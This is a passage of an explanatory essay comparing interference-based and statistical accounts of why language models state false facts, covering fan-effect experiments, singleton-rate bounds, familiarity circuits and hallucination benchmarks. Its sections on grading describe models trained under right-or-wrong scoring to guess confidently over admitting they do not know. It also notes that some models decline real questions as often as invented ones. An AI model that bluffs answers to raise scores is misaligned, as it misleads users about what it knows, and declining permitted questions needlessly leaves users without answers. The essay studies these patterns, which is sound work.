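In their first experiment, a prompt listed half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was on the list. Two of the six models, Mistral and SOLAR, were less confident that an unlisted bird was absent if it was a typical one, such as a robin. The other four, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, showed no significant correlation between typicality and confidence. The researchers interpret typicality as a kind of fan that models learn in pretraining, but typical birds also differ from unusual ones in other ways.

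Roberts and colleagues' second experiment repeated Anderson's design with 26 sentences, using only the two models that had shown an effect. Both models were less certain when rejecting a false sentence if the person in it appeared in more of the studied sentences. For places, the effect was weaker in Mistral and reversed in SOLAR. Neither model showed a significant effect for the studied sentences themselves, whereas people show one for both true and false sentences. Roberts and colleagues also note that the changes in probability may be too small to cause wrong answers.

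Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 pairs of invented objects and locations, and repeated this with five different lists. Each object and location appeared between 1 and 20 times, a number called its fan. As the fan rose from 1 to 20, the model continued to recognise nearly all the true pairs (97% at a fan of 1 and 99% at 20), but the share of recombined pairs that it wrongly accepted rose from 17% to 53%.

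ACT-R doesn't predict this pattern. In its equations, a higher fan weakens the fact itself, so the model's evidence for the true pairs should have fallen. Instead, it rose slightly, while the evidence for the false pairs rose a lot. Cao and colleagues point out that this better fits global-matching theories, in which people compare a test item with everything in memory and add up the matches.

Hintzman's version of global matching cubes each similarity before adding, so close matches count for much more than partial ones. A stored pair that shares only its object or only its location with the test pair has a similarity of 0.5, which counts as 0.125. At a fan of 1, a true pair scores 1 and a recombined pair scores 0.25, because it half-matches two stored pairs. At a fan of 4, a true pair scores 1.75 and a recombined pair scores 1. Recombined pairs therefore look as familiar at a fan of 4 as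 true pairs do at a fan of 1, and a fixed threshold for "yes" that accepts those true pairs would also accept the recombined ones.

In ACT-R, other facts take activation away from the right answer, whereas in global matching they add support to wrong answers, as they do in the additive memory and the interference hypothesis. The GPT-4.1 result is evidence that other facts add support to wrong answers, though only for judging pairs that were in the prompt.

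### Other effects in the same study

Some other tests by Cao and colleagues gave less support to the comparison with people. In the missing-word test, GPT-4.1 studied 120 words from eight lists. It recognised all of them, and it accepted the missing associated words 11% of the time, compared with 5% for other words it had not studied. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B accepted none of the missing words. People accept the missing words about as often as studied ones, yet Cao and colleagues call the GPT-4.1 result highly consistent with the human effect.

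They also tested whether repeating one fact makes the others harder to recognise, as it should in an additive memory, where a stronger fact adds more noise. People show this effect when they recall a list freely, but not when they only have to recognise its items. GPT-4.1 showed no significant effect either. This is weak evidence against additive noise, because the researchers repeated only one fact in a list of about 32, at most four extra times. In the experiments on knowledge overshadowing, the competing facts outnumbered the rare one by as much as a hundred to one.

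*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (Kolling, Vo and Toneva, 2025) looked inside models for competition between a prompt and what the models had already learned, which resembles proactive interference. Kolling and colleagues repeated pairs of tokens in the prompts of six models until the models could predict the second token from the first. Once accuracy had levelled off, the vectors of moderately similar pairs had moved apart, and they moved further apart when the second token resembled many other words in the vocabulary. This separation may have made the pairs easier to tell from their competitors, but the study did not measure false answers.

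### Removing the exact record

Unlike a person recalling a list from memory, a transformer can still access a list in its prompt, because its attention layers keep a separate key and value for every token. It has no such separate record for each fact stored in its weights.

Researchers can remove this record in hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with recurrent layers that compress the text so far into a state of fixed size. In the Qwen3.5 models, that state includes a matrix that each new token updates, much like the associative memory *W*. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave models a text, deleted either the attention record or the recurrent state, and then asked a question about the text.

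They used 100 lists of 8 to 10 associated words and asked whether a particular word was on the list. With only the recurrent state, the four main models answered "yes" at these rates:

| Model | Missing associated word | Missing unrelated word | Word on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Falcon-H1 3B | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

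The intact models never accepted an associated word that was missing from the list. In the two Qwen models, the state alone produced errors at rates similar to those Roediger and McDermott found in people. Falcon-H1 7B is a less clear case because it also accepted more than half of the unrelated missing words when it had only the attention record. In a single run, a larger Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had a rate of 0.29, but it recognised only about half the words on the list.

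The recurrent state also mixed up parts of words. After reading a list that contained "sunflower" and "moonlight", a model might accept "sunlight" as a word from the list. Qwen3.5 4B accepted such combinations 32% of the time, compared with 18% when the list contained only the first part and 5% when only the second. The other three main models showed the same pattern, but the 27-billion-parameter model accepted the words just as often when only one part had appeared.

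Of the prompt experiments, these come closest to interference in a shared store, but they don't show that crowding caused the errors. When Afendulev and colleagues asked for the value stored under a key in a small dictionary, the four models got every answer wrong when they had only the recurrent state. They failed even with very short dictionaries, so a lack of room can't be the reason. The models had trained with attention available and may never have learned to keep exact words in the recurrent state. Models with only recurrent layers have to learn this, and they can do some exact recall. Deleting half of a model's memory also puts it in a condition it never encountered in training.

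A more direct test would check whether the wrong values belonged to similar keys in the same dictionary, but Afendulev and colleagues scored only whether the first word of the answer was right.

### Famous entities have more facts

Language models have more trouble with obscure people than with famous ones. The fan effect alone predicts the opposite, because a famous person has far more facts attached than an obscure one.

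ACT-R can resolve this because practice offsets the effect of fan. If someone meets a fact at regular intervals, its strength *B* rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of meetings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has seen two facts about an obscure sculptor, three times each, and 200 facts about a famous one, 300 times each. Each of the famous sculptor's facts is then stronger by ln 100, or 4.6. The famous sculptor's fan is also 100 times larger, but the name is only one of two cues in a question such as "Where was this sculptor born?", so the larger fan lowers activation by only half as much, 2.3. That leaves the famous sculptor's facts with a net advantage of 2.3. With these weights, fame helps whenever exposures per fact grow faster than the square root of the number of facts.

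The fan effect could still matter for rare facts about famous people. If the model had seen one of the famous sculptor's facts only three times, that fact would have no extra strength to offset the effect of the larger fan. ACT-R therefore predicts that a model will recall a fact about a famous person less well than a fact about an obscure person that it has seen equally often.

The closest evidence doesn't show a fan effect, in which each fact about a subject becomes harder to recall as more facts are linked to it. Kandpal and colleagues found that a subject's overall frequency was unrelated to models' accuracy on its rarest facts. The models got most of these questions wrong, which could hide a small effect. Fame could also give a name a more distinct key for retrieving its facts, and that benefit might cancel the interference among them.

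Counting every fact about a person may also be the wrong way to measure interference. If a language model retrieves a fact using both the name and the relation, a sculptor's exhibitions should hardly interfere with recall of the sculptor's birthplace. Facts of the same kind are more likely to interfere, such as Adam Kalai's ties to Harvard and MIT when the question is where he took his doctorate. Researchers could test this by training a model on text about invented scientists, some with ties to one university and others with ties to three, that states where each scientist took a doctorate equally often. If interference causes the errors, the model should give more wrong answers about the scientists with three ties, and those answers should usually name one of the scientist's other two universities.

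## Statistical explanations that need no interference

A learner with unlimited memory that kept every training fact in a separate slot would have no crosstalk and lose nothing, but it could still confabulate. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a learner trained to imitate text will sometimes produce a date anyway. In the statistical account, estimating how often this must happen requires only the training data and no assumptions about how a model stores facts.

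### Estimating what the data leave out

The estimate relies on an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose a training set contains 100 statements of people's birthdays, with five statements for each of 16 people and one for each of another 20. The Good–Turing estimate is 20/100, so about 20% of further statements from the same source should be about someone new.

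If we hide one of the 100 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the person in it is missing from the other 99, because 20 of the statements are about people who appear only once. The next statement from the source relates to all 100 in almost the same way, so the chance that it is about a new person is also about 20%.

A hundred statements are too few to guarantee that the estimate is accurate. Kalai and colleagues quote a result showing that, with a million statements, the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the truth with 99% confidence, however unevenly people appear in the source.

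### Why a calibrated model invents facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to derive a minimum rate of false statements. They consider a model that writes without a prompt after training on documents that contain only true statements, at most one per document. The statements are arbitrary, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, and no rule allows a reader to infer one from the others.

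They also consider how well the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if the statements it produces with about the same probability have, on average, that probability in real text.

Suppose 20% of real text states facts that are missing from the training data. A calibrated model must assign at least about 20% of its probability to statements that aren't in that data. It has no information to separate the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. The rate of false statements is therefore at least the singleton rate, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small.

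A model that only repeated its training text would never state a falsehood. But it would assign no probability to the 20% of real text that is new, so its miscalibration would be at least 20% and the bound would drop to zero. Such a model would also predict text poorly. Kalai and Vempala point out that a phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", but a model that writes whole sentences on the same principle will invent claims about what people ate for lunch.

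### Generating an answer and judging one

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to questions and to the answer "I don't know" by comparing two tasks. One is to generate a valid statement. The other is to judge whether a given statement is valid, when half the test statements come from true text and half are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can do the second task by accepting a statement when its probability exceeds 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible falsehoods. Without prompts, the two error rates are related by

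generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid statements. The miscalibration term δ compares the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements with their total probability in real text.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to misjudge a statement:

- **Accepting a falsehood.** Each falsehood makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test. If the model accepts it, the model generates it with a probability above 1/*E*, which is more than twice as much.
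- **Rejecting a truth.** Suppose the rejected truths make up 10% of real text, and so 5% of the test. A calibrated model also gives 10% of its probability to statements it rejects. The truths among them get at most 1/*E* each, or *V*/*E* in total, so the rest of the 10% goes to falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small after pretraining. δ equals the rate at which the training loss would change if the probabilities of all accepted statements were scaled up or down together. If δ were large, this adjustment would improve the model's predictions, and training should already have made it. Later training can increase δ. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, so the bound applies mainly to models that have had only pretraining.

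The inequality holds regardless of why judging statements is hard. One cause Kalai and colleagues discuss is a model too simple for the task. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so its prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" depends only on "out of", which doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. A model whose stored facts interfere would also misjudge statements, so the inequality is compatible with the interference hypothesis. The next step, which concerns facts missing from the data, doesn't require interference.

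### The birthday bound

In the arbitrary-facts model, each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list and independently of all other answers. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". A question is a singleton if the text answers it exactly once, and the singleton rate *sr* is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. With 99% probability, the error rate of any model trained on this text is at least

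*sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *E* is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The second term allows for lucky guesses and valid abstentions, and the third for chance variation in the training sample.

The proof relies on the training text containing no information about the birthday of a person it omits. We can therefore treat that birthday as if it were drawn after training, when the model's judgements about every possible date are already fixed. On average, those judgements are no better than chance at telling the right date from a wrong one. The judging error on omitted questions is thus one half, and doubling it gives the whole share of omitted questions, which the singleton rate estimates.

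A birthday has 364 wrong answers, not counting leap years. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound gives:

| Training examples | Lost to 2/*E*, in points | Lost to sampling, in points | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5 | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 0.2 | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues also describe a learner that nearly reaches this minimum. It memorises every answer in the training text. For questions the text never answers, it abstains at the rate found in the text and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is about one in five (at most 20.1%), even with unlimited memory.

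This learner gets every singleton right. The singleton rate estimates how often questions will be about people the text omits. It doesn't imply that a model will get the singletons themselves wrong, so if a model has seen a birthday once and gives a wrong date, that error doesn't follow from the theorem.

Kalai and colleagues say informally that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. In the formula, the first figure is a percentage of statements, not of people. In the earlier example, 20 of the 36 people appear once, which is 56% of the people but 20% of the statements. The predicted error rate applies when people ask each question as often as it comes up in the training text. A test that asks about everyone equally often would include many more people whom the text omits, so its error rate could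 be much higher. Tests of rare entities favour questions about such people by design.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of this work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast birthdays with the capitals of countries, which all appear repeatedly in the training text and which models rarely get wrong. They also argue that removing errors from the training text and adding abstentions to it would not be enough to prevent most confabulations.

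### Relaxing the assumptions

Most facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. An Austrian surname, for example, is some evidence of an Austrian birthplace. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They add a frontier of candidate statements that the data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out. If each candidate has a one-in-five chance of being true, a model that draws on this frontier should produce one true new statement for every four false ones.

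They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The right answers had become public only after the models' original training data ended. Training sets with more singletons led to more correct discoveries in two families of open models, and differences in data diversity didn't explain the result. The singleton rate therefore seems to govern how often a model produces new claims, while the patterns in the subject determine how many of those claims are true, so almost no new claims about birthdays would be true.

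Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that a model can avoid false statements only by giving up innovation, their term for the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. If one unseen statement in a thousand is true and the model can't distinguish it from the false ones, nearly everything new the model generates will be false, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't change this for a model that continues to innovate.

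That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that nearly all unseen statements are false. It also does not explain why the model produces unseen statements. A model that has seen every relevant fact but mixes up two of them will also produce an unseen statement, so the result covers errors from interference as well as errors from missing facts.

A separate line of theory studies generators that must produce valid strings from a set they know only through examples. It examines the tradeoff between errors and breadth, meaning how much of the set the generator covers. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that, for some collections of sets, a certain error rate is unavoidable however narrow the output, and tolerating more errors than that doesn't allow broader coverage. This theory doesn't involve stored associations either, but it also doesn't deal with individual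 facts and how often they appear.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by varying how often facts repeat. They first used film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on samples of 10,000 records. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%.

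The interference hypothesis predicts the same rise. The number of training records was fixed, so a higher singleton rate also meant more different facts to store, up to 10,000 when every record appeared once.

Bigram models also have a crude form of interference. Two films with the same director share an entry in the model's table, so a generated record can start with one film and end with the genre and year of the other. Miao and Kearns mention that models using more of the preceding items memorise better and produce fewer false records. The singleton rate is a property of the data, so it can't explain a difference between models trained on the same data. The bound's miscalibration term allows for such differences, but it measures the mismatch between model and text without explaining it. Miao and Kearns found that the numerical relation varied considerably with the type and capacity of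 the model, and treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

They also fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies, and lower singleton rates again led to fewer false statements. They then made one of them, T5-small, overconfident about some people by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. With a singleton rate of about 28%, this reduced false statements in freely written biographies by roughly 40%.

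The model's accuracy on direct prompts, such as one asking for a named person's birthday, stayed about the same. The repetition probably made the model generate text more often about people whose facts it had already learned, without teaching it much about the others, so it would help little when a user asks about a particular obscure person. The timing of the repetition also mattered, which the bound doesn't predict. In two GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%.

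### With enough data, and with every fact seen

The singleton theorem doesn't imply that errors must persist as the data grow. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough error-free data can make the probability of a false answer arbitrarily small. The paper responds to a different theory, which uses computability results to show that every language model errs on infinitely many inputs. An infinite set of inputs can still have a very small total probability. For example, if the first question on an endless list makes up half of all queries, the second a quarter, and so on, the questions after the twentieth together make up only about one query in a million.

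The proof uses a rote memoriser, which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. With enough data, it will have stored nearly every question anyone is likely to ask. The singleton rate would by then be close to zero, so the two theorems are consistent. Suzuki and colleagues set aside Kalai and Vempala's result as a case where the training data differ from the real world, but that result requires only that the training data be a finite sample from the same source.

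For questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. They present the theorem as a reply to claims of inevitability, not as a practical method. In practice, singletons may persist as datasets grow. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few entities are very common and most are rare, a constant fraction of them often appears exactly once at any scale, because more text also introduces more obscure entities.

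Guo and Li proved in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that limited memory causes errors even on facts the model has seen, so a singleton rate of zero wouldn't guarantee an error rate of zero. Kalai and Vempala say their argument gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once. Their example is scholarly references, which a model has no statistical reason to invent because even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV and in several indexes. They suggest that models may do so because of limited capacity. Much of the evidence on rare entities concerns facts that appear more than once, including the trivia questions that BLOOM-176B mostly got wrong even though ten training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. The perfect memoriser would have answered correctly whenever one of those documents stated the fact.

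The theorem also doesn't predict which wrong answer a model will give, because it limits only the total probability of wrong answers. In the arbitrary-facts model, every answer is equally likely to be right, so the memoriser guesses each one equally often. If a quarter of the people in the data came from Vienna, a good guesser would name Vienna more often. A model that always gave the birthplace of the most similar famous person could have the same total error rate.

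### Where the predictions differ

Both accounts can be true, since data can be missing and stored facts can also interfere. The theorem sets a minimum error rate, so additional errors can't refute it. An experiment can show only whether something else adds to that minimum, and for that researchers need to know which facts the model saw, as they do when they use invented facts or public training data.

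The first difference between the accounts is how errors change when a model gains capacity but its data stay the same. In the statistical account, errors stop falling once the model has learned everything in the data, because a larger model can't recover a birthday missing from the data. In the interference account, errors on rare facts in the data keep falling as random overlap shrinks, though very similar keys may remain a problem. In the adapter experiments described earlier, larger adapters got far fewer of the injected facts wrong. Missing data can't explain errors on facts in the training set, but a larger adapter also has more room to store facts, so the result doesn't single out interference.

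The pretraining test proposed earlier separates the two explanations more clearly. Suppose a training set mentions a million people once each and another million nine times each, so the singleton rate is 10%. Researchers then add a million people with similar names, each mentioned ten times, and train long enough that the model sees the original statements as often as before. This lowers the singleton rate to 5%, and the statistical minimum falls with it. The perfect memoriser would answer questions about the original people as well as before, whereas interference predicts more errors about them, especially about those mentioned once. Missing data also can't explain the damage that Kaplan and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned on city-like names, because the model had already learned the facts it lost.

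Which wrong answer a model gives could help distinguish the statistical account from the interference account, even for people absent from the training data. A learner without interference should guess based on how common each answer is and any clues in the question. In real data, such guesses can look like interference, because similar people often come from similar places, so copying a similar person's birthplace may be a sensible guess. The test therefore needs invented people with random birthplaces, so that similar names carry no information about birthplace.

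Researchers could train two models on the same invented people, but swap the birthplaces of a famous sculptor from Vienna and an equally famous, unrelated person from Prague in the second model's training data. Each city would appear as often as before, so a guess based on frequency shouldn't change. If wrong answers about an obscure sculptor with a similar name moved from Vienna to Prague, they would have to come from the famous sculptor's stored fact.

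## Why a model answers instead of saying it does not know

When a model is asked where an obscure sculptor was born, a stored fact about a famous sculptor may give "Vienna" the highest score. The model could still say that it doesn't know. It confabulates only if its memory returns a wrong candidate and it states that candidate. Interference can explain the wrong candidate, but a full account must also explain why the model states it.

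Suppose two models both retrieve the wrong birthplace for 40% of little-known sculptors (the numbers are invented). The first gives that birthplace as its answer in 90% of those cases, and the second in 10%. The first therefore confabulates a birthplace for 36% of the sculptors and the second for 4%, although they retrieve the wrong birthplace equally often.

### Signals that a name is familiar

Language models carry internal signals of whether they recognise a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into simpler components. They found directions that mark whether the model can recall facts about an entity, such as an athlete or a film.

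They then artificially strengthened these directions, a technique called steering. This could make a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes of unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused.

The autoencoders had learned these directions from the base model, which had no chat training, yet the directions still affected the chat model's refusals. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed a mechanism the base model already had.

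The same directions disrupt the attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, which is the extraction step Geva and colleagues described. The two events are therefore not fully independent. A model that treats a name as unknown is more likely to decline, but it may also retrieve a worse candidate.

Anthropic's 2025 circuit study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such signals might lead to an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks that model a question, features that produce a refusal are active by default, but features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The name "Michael Jordan" activates these familiar-name features, so the model answers that Jordan plays basketball. The model declines to answer about "Michael Batkin", an invented name that doesn't activate them. When the researchers switched on the features for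 a known answer, the model said that Batkin played chess.

Steering can't have supplied a fact about Batkin, because there was none. It removed the refusal, and the model stated whatever candidate remained.

### How a half-familiar name gets an answer

This circuit can fail because a person's name can be familiar to a model even when the model cannot recall the fact in question. The Anthropic researchers asked the model for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. They suggest that the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall a specific paper. Adam Kalai's dissertation may be a similar case, since a model could have seen Kalai's name on many papers without learning the dissertation's title.

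This kind of misfire can happen without interference. The model correctly recognises the person but wrongly treats that recognition as a sign that it has the answer. Interference might still determine which answer it gives. The image-recognition paper is one of the best known in Karpathy's field, so the model could have named it because a stronger fact intruded or simply because it was an obvious guess.

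Interference could also make the familiarity signal wrong. Suppose a model measures a name's familiarity by multiplying its overlap with each stored name by that stored name's strength, then adding up the results. A little-known sculptor whose name is stored with strength 1 and overlaps with no other stored name scores 1. A stranger whose name is not stored, but overlaps by 0.3 with the names of three famous people, each stored with strength 5, scores 4.5. If the model answers whenever familiarity exceeds 2, it will answer questions about the stranger but not about the sculptor.

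If the three famous people come from different cities, each city gets a score of only 1.5. The overlaps add up in the familiarity signal but are divided among the possible answers, so interference could make a name look very familiar without strongly favouring any one birthplace. The model would then answer instead of refusing, but the city it names could easily change with the wording of the question.

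Real familiarity features may not add up overlaps in this way. Researchers could test this with two groups of invented people. One group would have ordinary names and many known facts, but no recorded birthplace. The other would have no known facts, but names that resemble those of famous people. If the features responded strongly to the second group, the misfire would itself be interference. If they responded only to the first, the misfire would come from treating knowledge of other facts about a person as knowledge of their birthplace.

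A model will probably mistake some new names for stored ones. Recognising stored names is a membership test, and Guo and Li proved that a membership test with limited memory must accept some items it never stored.

### What tests reward

Even an accurate familiarity signal reduces confabulation only if training has taught the model to act on it. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests encourage models to guess instead when they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

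If a model's best candidate has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and declining earns zero, so answering scores better whenever *p* is above zero. Even guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. The exception, WildBench, rates responses on a scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response that contains a false statement.

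They propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows how the penalty changes the best choice for a model that is 60% confident in its answer:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
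|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | above 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | above 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | above 90% | −3.0 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the confidence threshold for answering. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a cautious model can be best under one penalty and a bold model under another. They also want to change the main tests instead of adding more tests of hallucination, because a few specialised tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still raises a model's expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

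The calculation is sound, but it shows only that an incentive exists. The incentive's effect on a model depends on how developers train and select their models. Models often decline to answer, which they would never do if the test score were the only influence. A direct test would be to train the same model under both kinds of grading and compare how often each version guessed about the same entities.

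Kang and colleagues found evidence that training can change this behaviour. When they trained a model to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", it learned to give that response to other unfamiliar questions. The familiarity signal could therefore estimate how likely the model is to have the answer, while the training reward could set how high that estimate must be before the model answers.

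The grading argument also completes the statistical account by explaining why later training may fail to remove the errors left after pretraining, which the singleton theorem describes.

### Describing things that do not exist

Questions about invented things help separate a model's decision to answer from its knowledge, because any specific answer must be false. For *PhantomBench*, Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen generated more than 60,000 invented names and terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining pieces of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in Dolma, a corpus of more than 2 trillion tokens, though a few of the rest may still refer to something real.

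They asked some questions that left open whether the thing existed and others that assumed it did, such as "Where did it take place?" The table gives the share of questions about invented events, works and places that four of the 21 models failed to decline:

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
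| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

GPT-OSS 20B nearly always said no when asked whether invented things existed, but gave a location for most of them when asked where they took place. The model may have had a usable signal that the names were unfamiliar and failed to act on it. However, part of the difference could come from a general tendency to answer "no" to questions about existence. When asked for a location, the model also has to overcome the user's false assumption that the thing exists.

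Llama 3.1 8B rarely made anything up, but this doesn't show that it recognised the names as false. Jung and Gonen found that the models that most often declined to answer questions about invented things also tended to decline more questions about real ones. A model can confabulate less by declining more questions of both kinds.

The comparison used real names and terms, counting those that appeared at most 15 times in Dolma as rare and those that appeared at least 500 times as common. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer questions about invented things correlated more strongly with the rate for rare things (0.755) than with the rate for common ones (0.322). The models also declined in similar ways, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typing error.

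This is consistent with a familiarity signal that is close to zero for both rare and invented things. But a correlation doesn't show that the rates were equal. A model could decline to answer about 80% of invented things and 40% of rare ones, and the correlation would still be high if the models ranked in the same order on both. The correlation with common things may be weaker partly because models seldom decline to answer about them, which leaves less variation to measure.

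Larger models were not always more cautious. In the Qwen3 family, the share of place questions about invented things that the model answered fell from 33% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model answered 4%, and its 70-billion-parameter model answered 36%. More dimensions should reduce random crosstalk and make it easier to recognise that a name is unfamiliar. The rise in the largest models suggests that differences in training outweighed any such benefit, although a larger model could also store more real names that resemble an invented one.

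A model that declines to answer can still make false statements. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses in which models declined and found false claims about related subjects in 11 of them. A model may correctly say that it doesn't know a term and then confabulate about the nearest real term.

### Strong models guess at very different rates

Recent tests of leading models show how much the tendency to guess instead of declining can vary. *AA-Omniscience*, a knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures this tendency with a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. In the current version, models get 3,000 open questions once each, without tools such as web search, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

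GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Of these four models, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed the most, even though it answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Argon answered only 48% of the questions correctly, but it answered only about 2% wrongly and did not answer most of the rest. Carbon answered 58% correctly and about 5% wrongly.

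Low rates can also come from models that know very little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate listed on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

The rate also depends on which questions are asked. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a rate of 15% in September, before the firm updated the test. The update removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones and revised faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Argon's rate on the updated test was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Comparisons are therefore safest within one version of the test, and even a large difference may not hold for other kinds of question.

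The original paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), had already found that one model can know more than another and still guess more often when it does not know the answer. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly with a rate of 26%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions and Haiku to about 22%.

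Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If the newer model had declined questions at random, it would have lost many correct answers. It was probably better at identifying which of its candidate answers were wrong, although extra knowledge could have made up for some correct answers lost by declining.

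Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test with much the same argument about grading as Kalai and colleagues. Its overall model ranking now includes both accuracy and hallucination rate, with accuracy counting twice as much. With these weights, a model with Argon's results would gain from answering one more question only if it were at least 50% confident. Developers who want a high rank therefore have some reason to train their models to decline questions.

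None of these rates measures interference directly. When a model declines to answer, researchers cannot see its best candidate answer, which may be right or wrong. If Argon had guessed on all the questions it declined and got 10% of them right, its accuracy would have risen to about 53%. To compare what the models remember, researchers would have to make every model give its best answer and, in a separate test, let it decline.

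A model that declines to answer when its best candidate has a low score should avoid many errors from random crosstalk. Errors that come from a similar, better-known entity would more often remain, because these wrong answers can score as high as a real memory. The interference hypothesis therefore predicts that such errors will make up a larger share of a cautious model's errors than of a less cautious model's. Checking this would require tracing the wrong answers to their sources, which isn't possible from the published rates.

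## How to tell a retrieval error from missing knowledge

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model never stored the fact or stored it and failed to retrieve it. If a model gets 40% of questions about obscure people wrong, it may have stored all of those facts or none of them. A right answer doesn't prove that the fact was stored either, since some are lucky guesses. Even researchers who add the facts to the training data themselves must still test which ones the model stored.

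Telling an encoding failure from a recall failure requires testing the same fact a second time, either by asking about it differently or by examining the model's internal vectors. The result matters for the interference hypothesis because a competing fact can block the right answer only if the model has stored that answer.

### Asking again in other words

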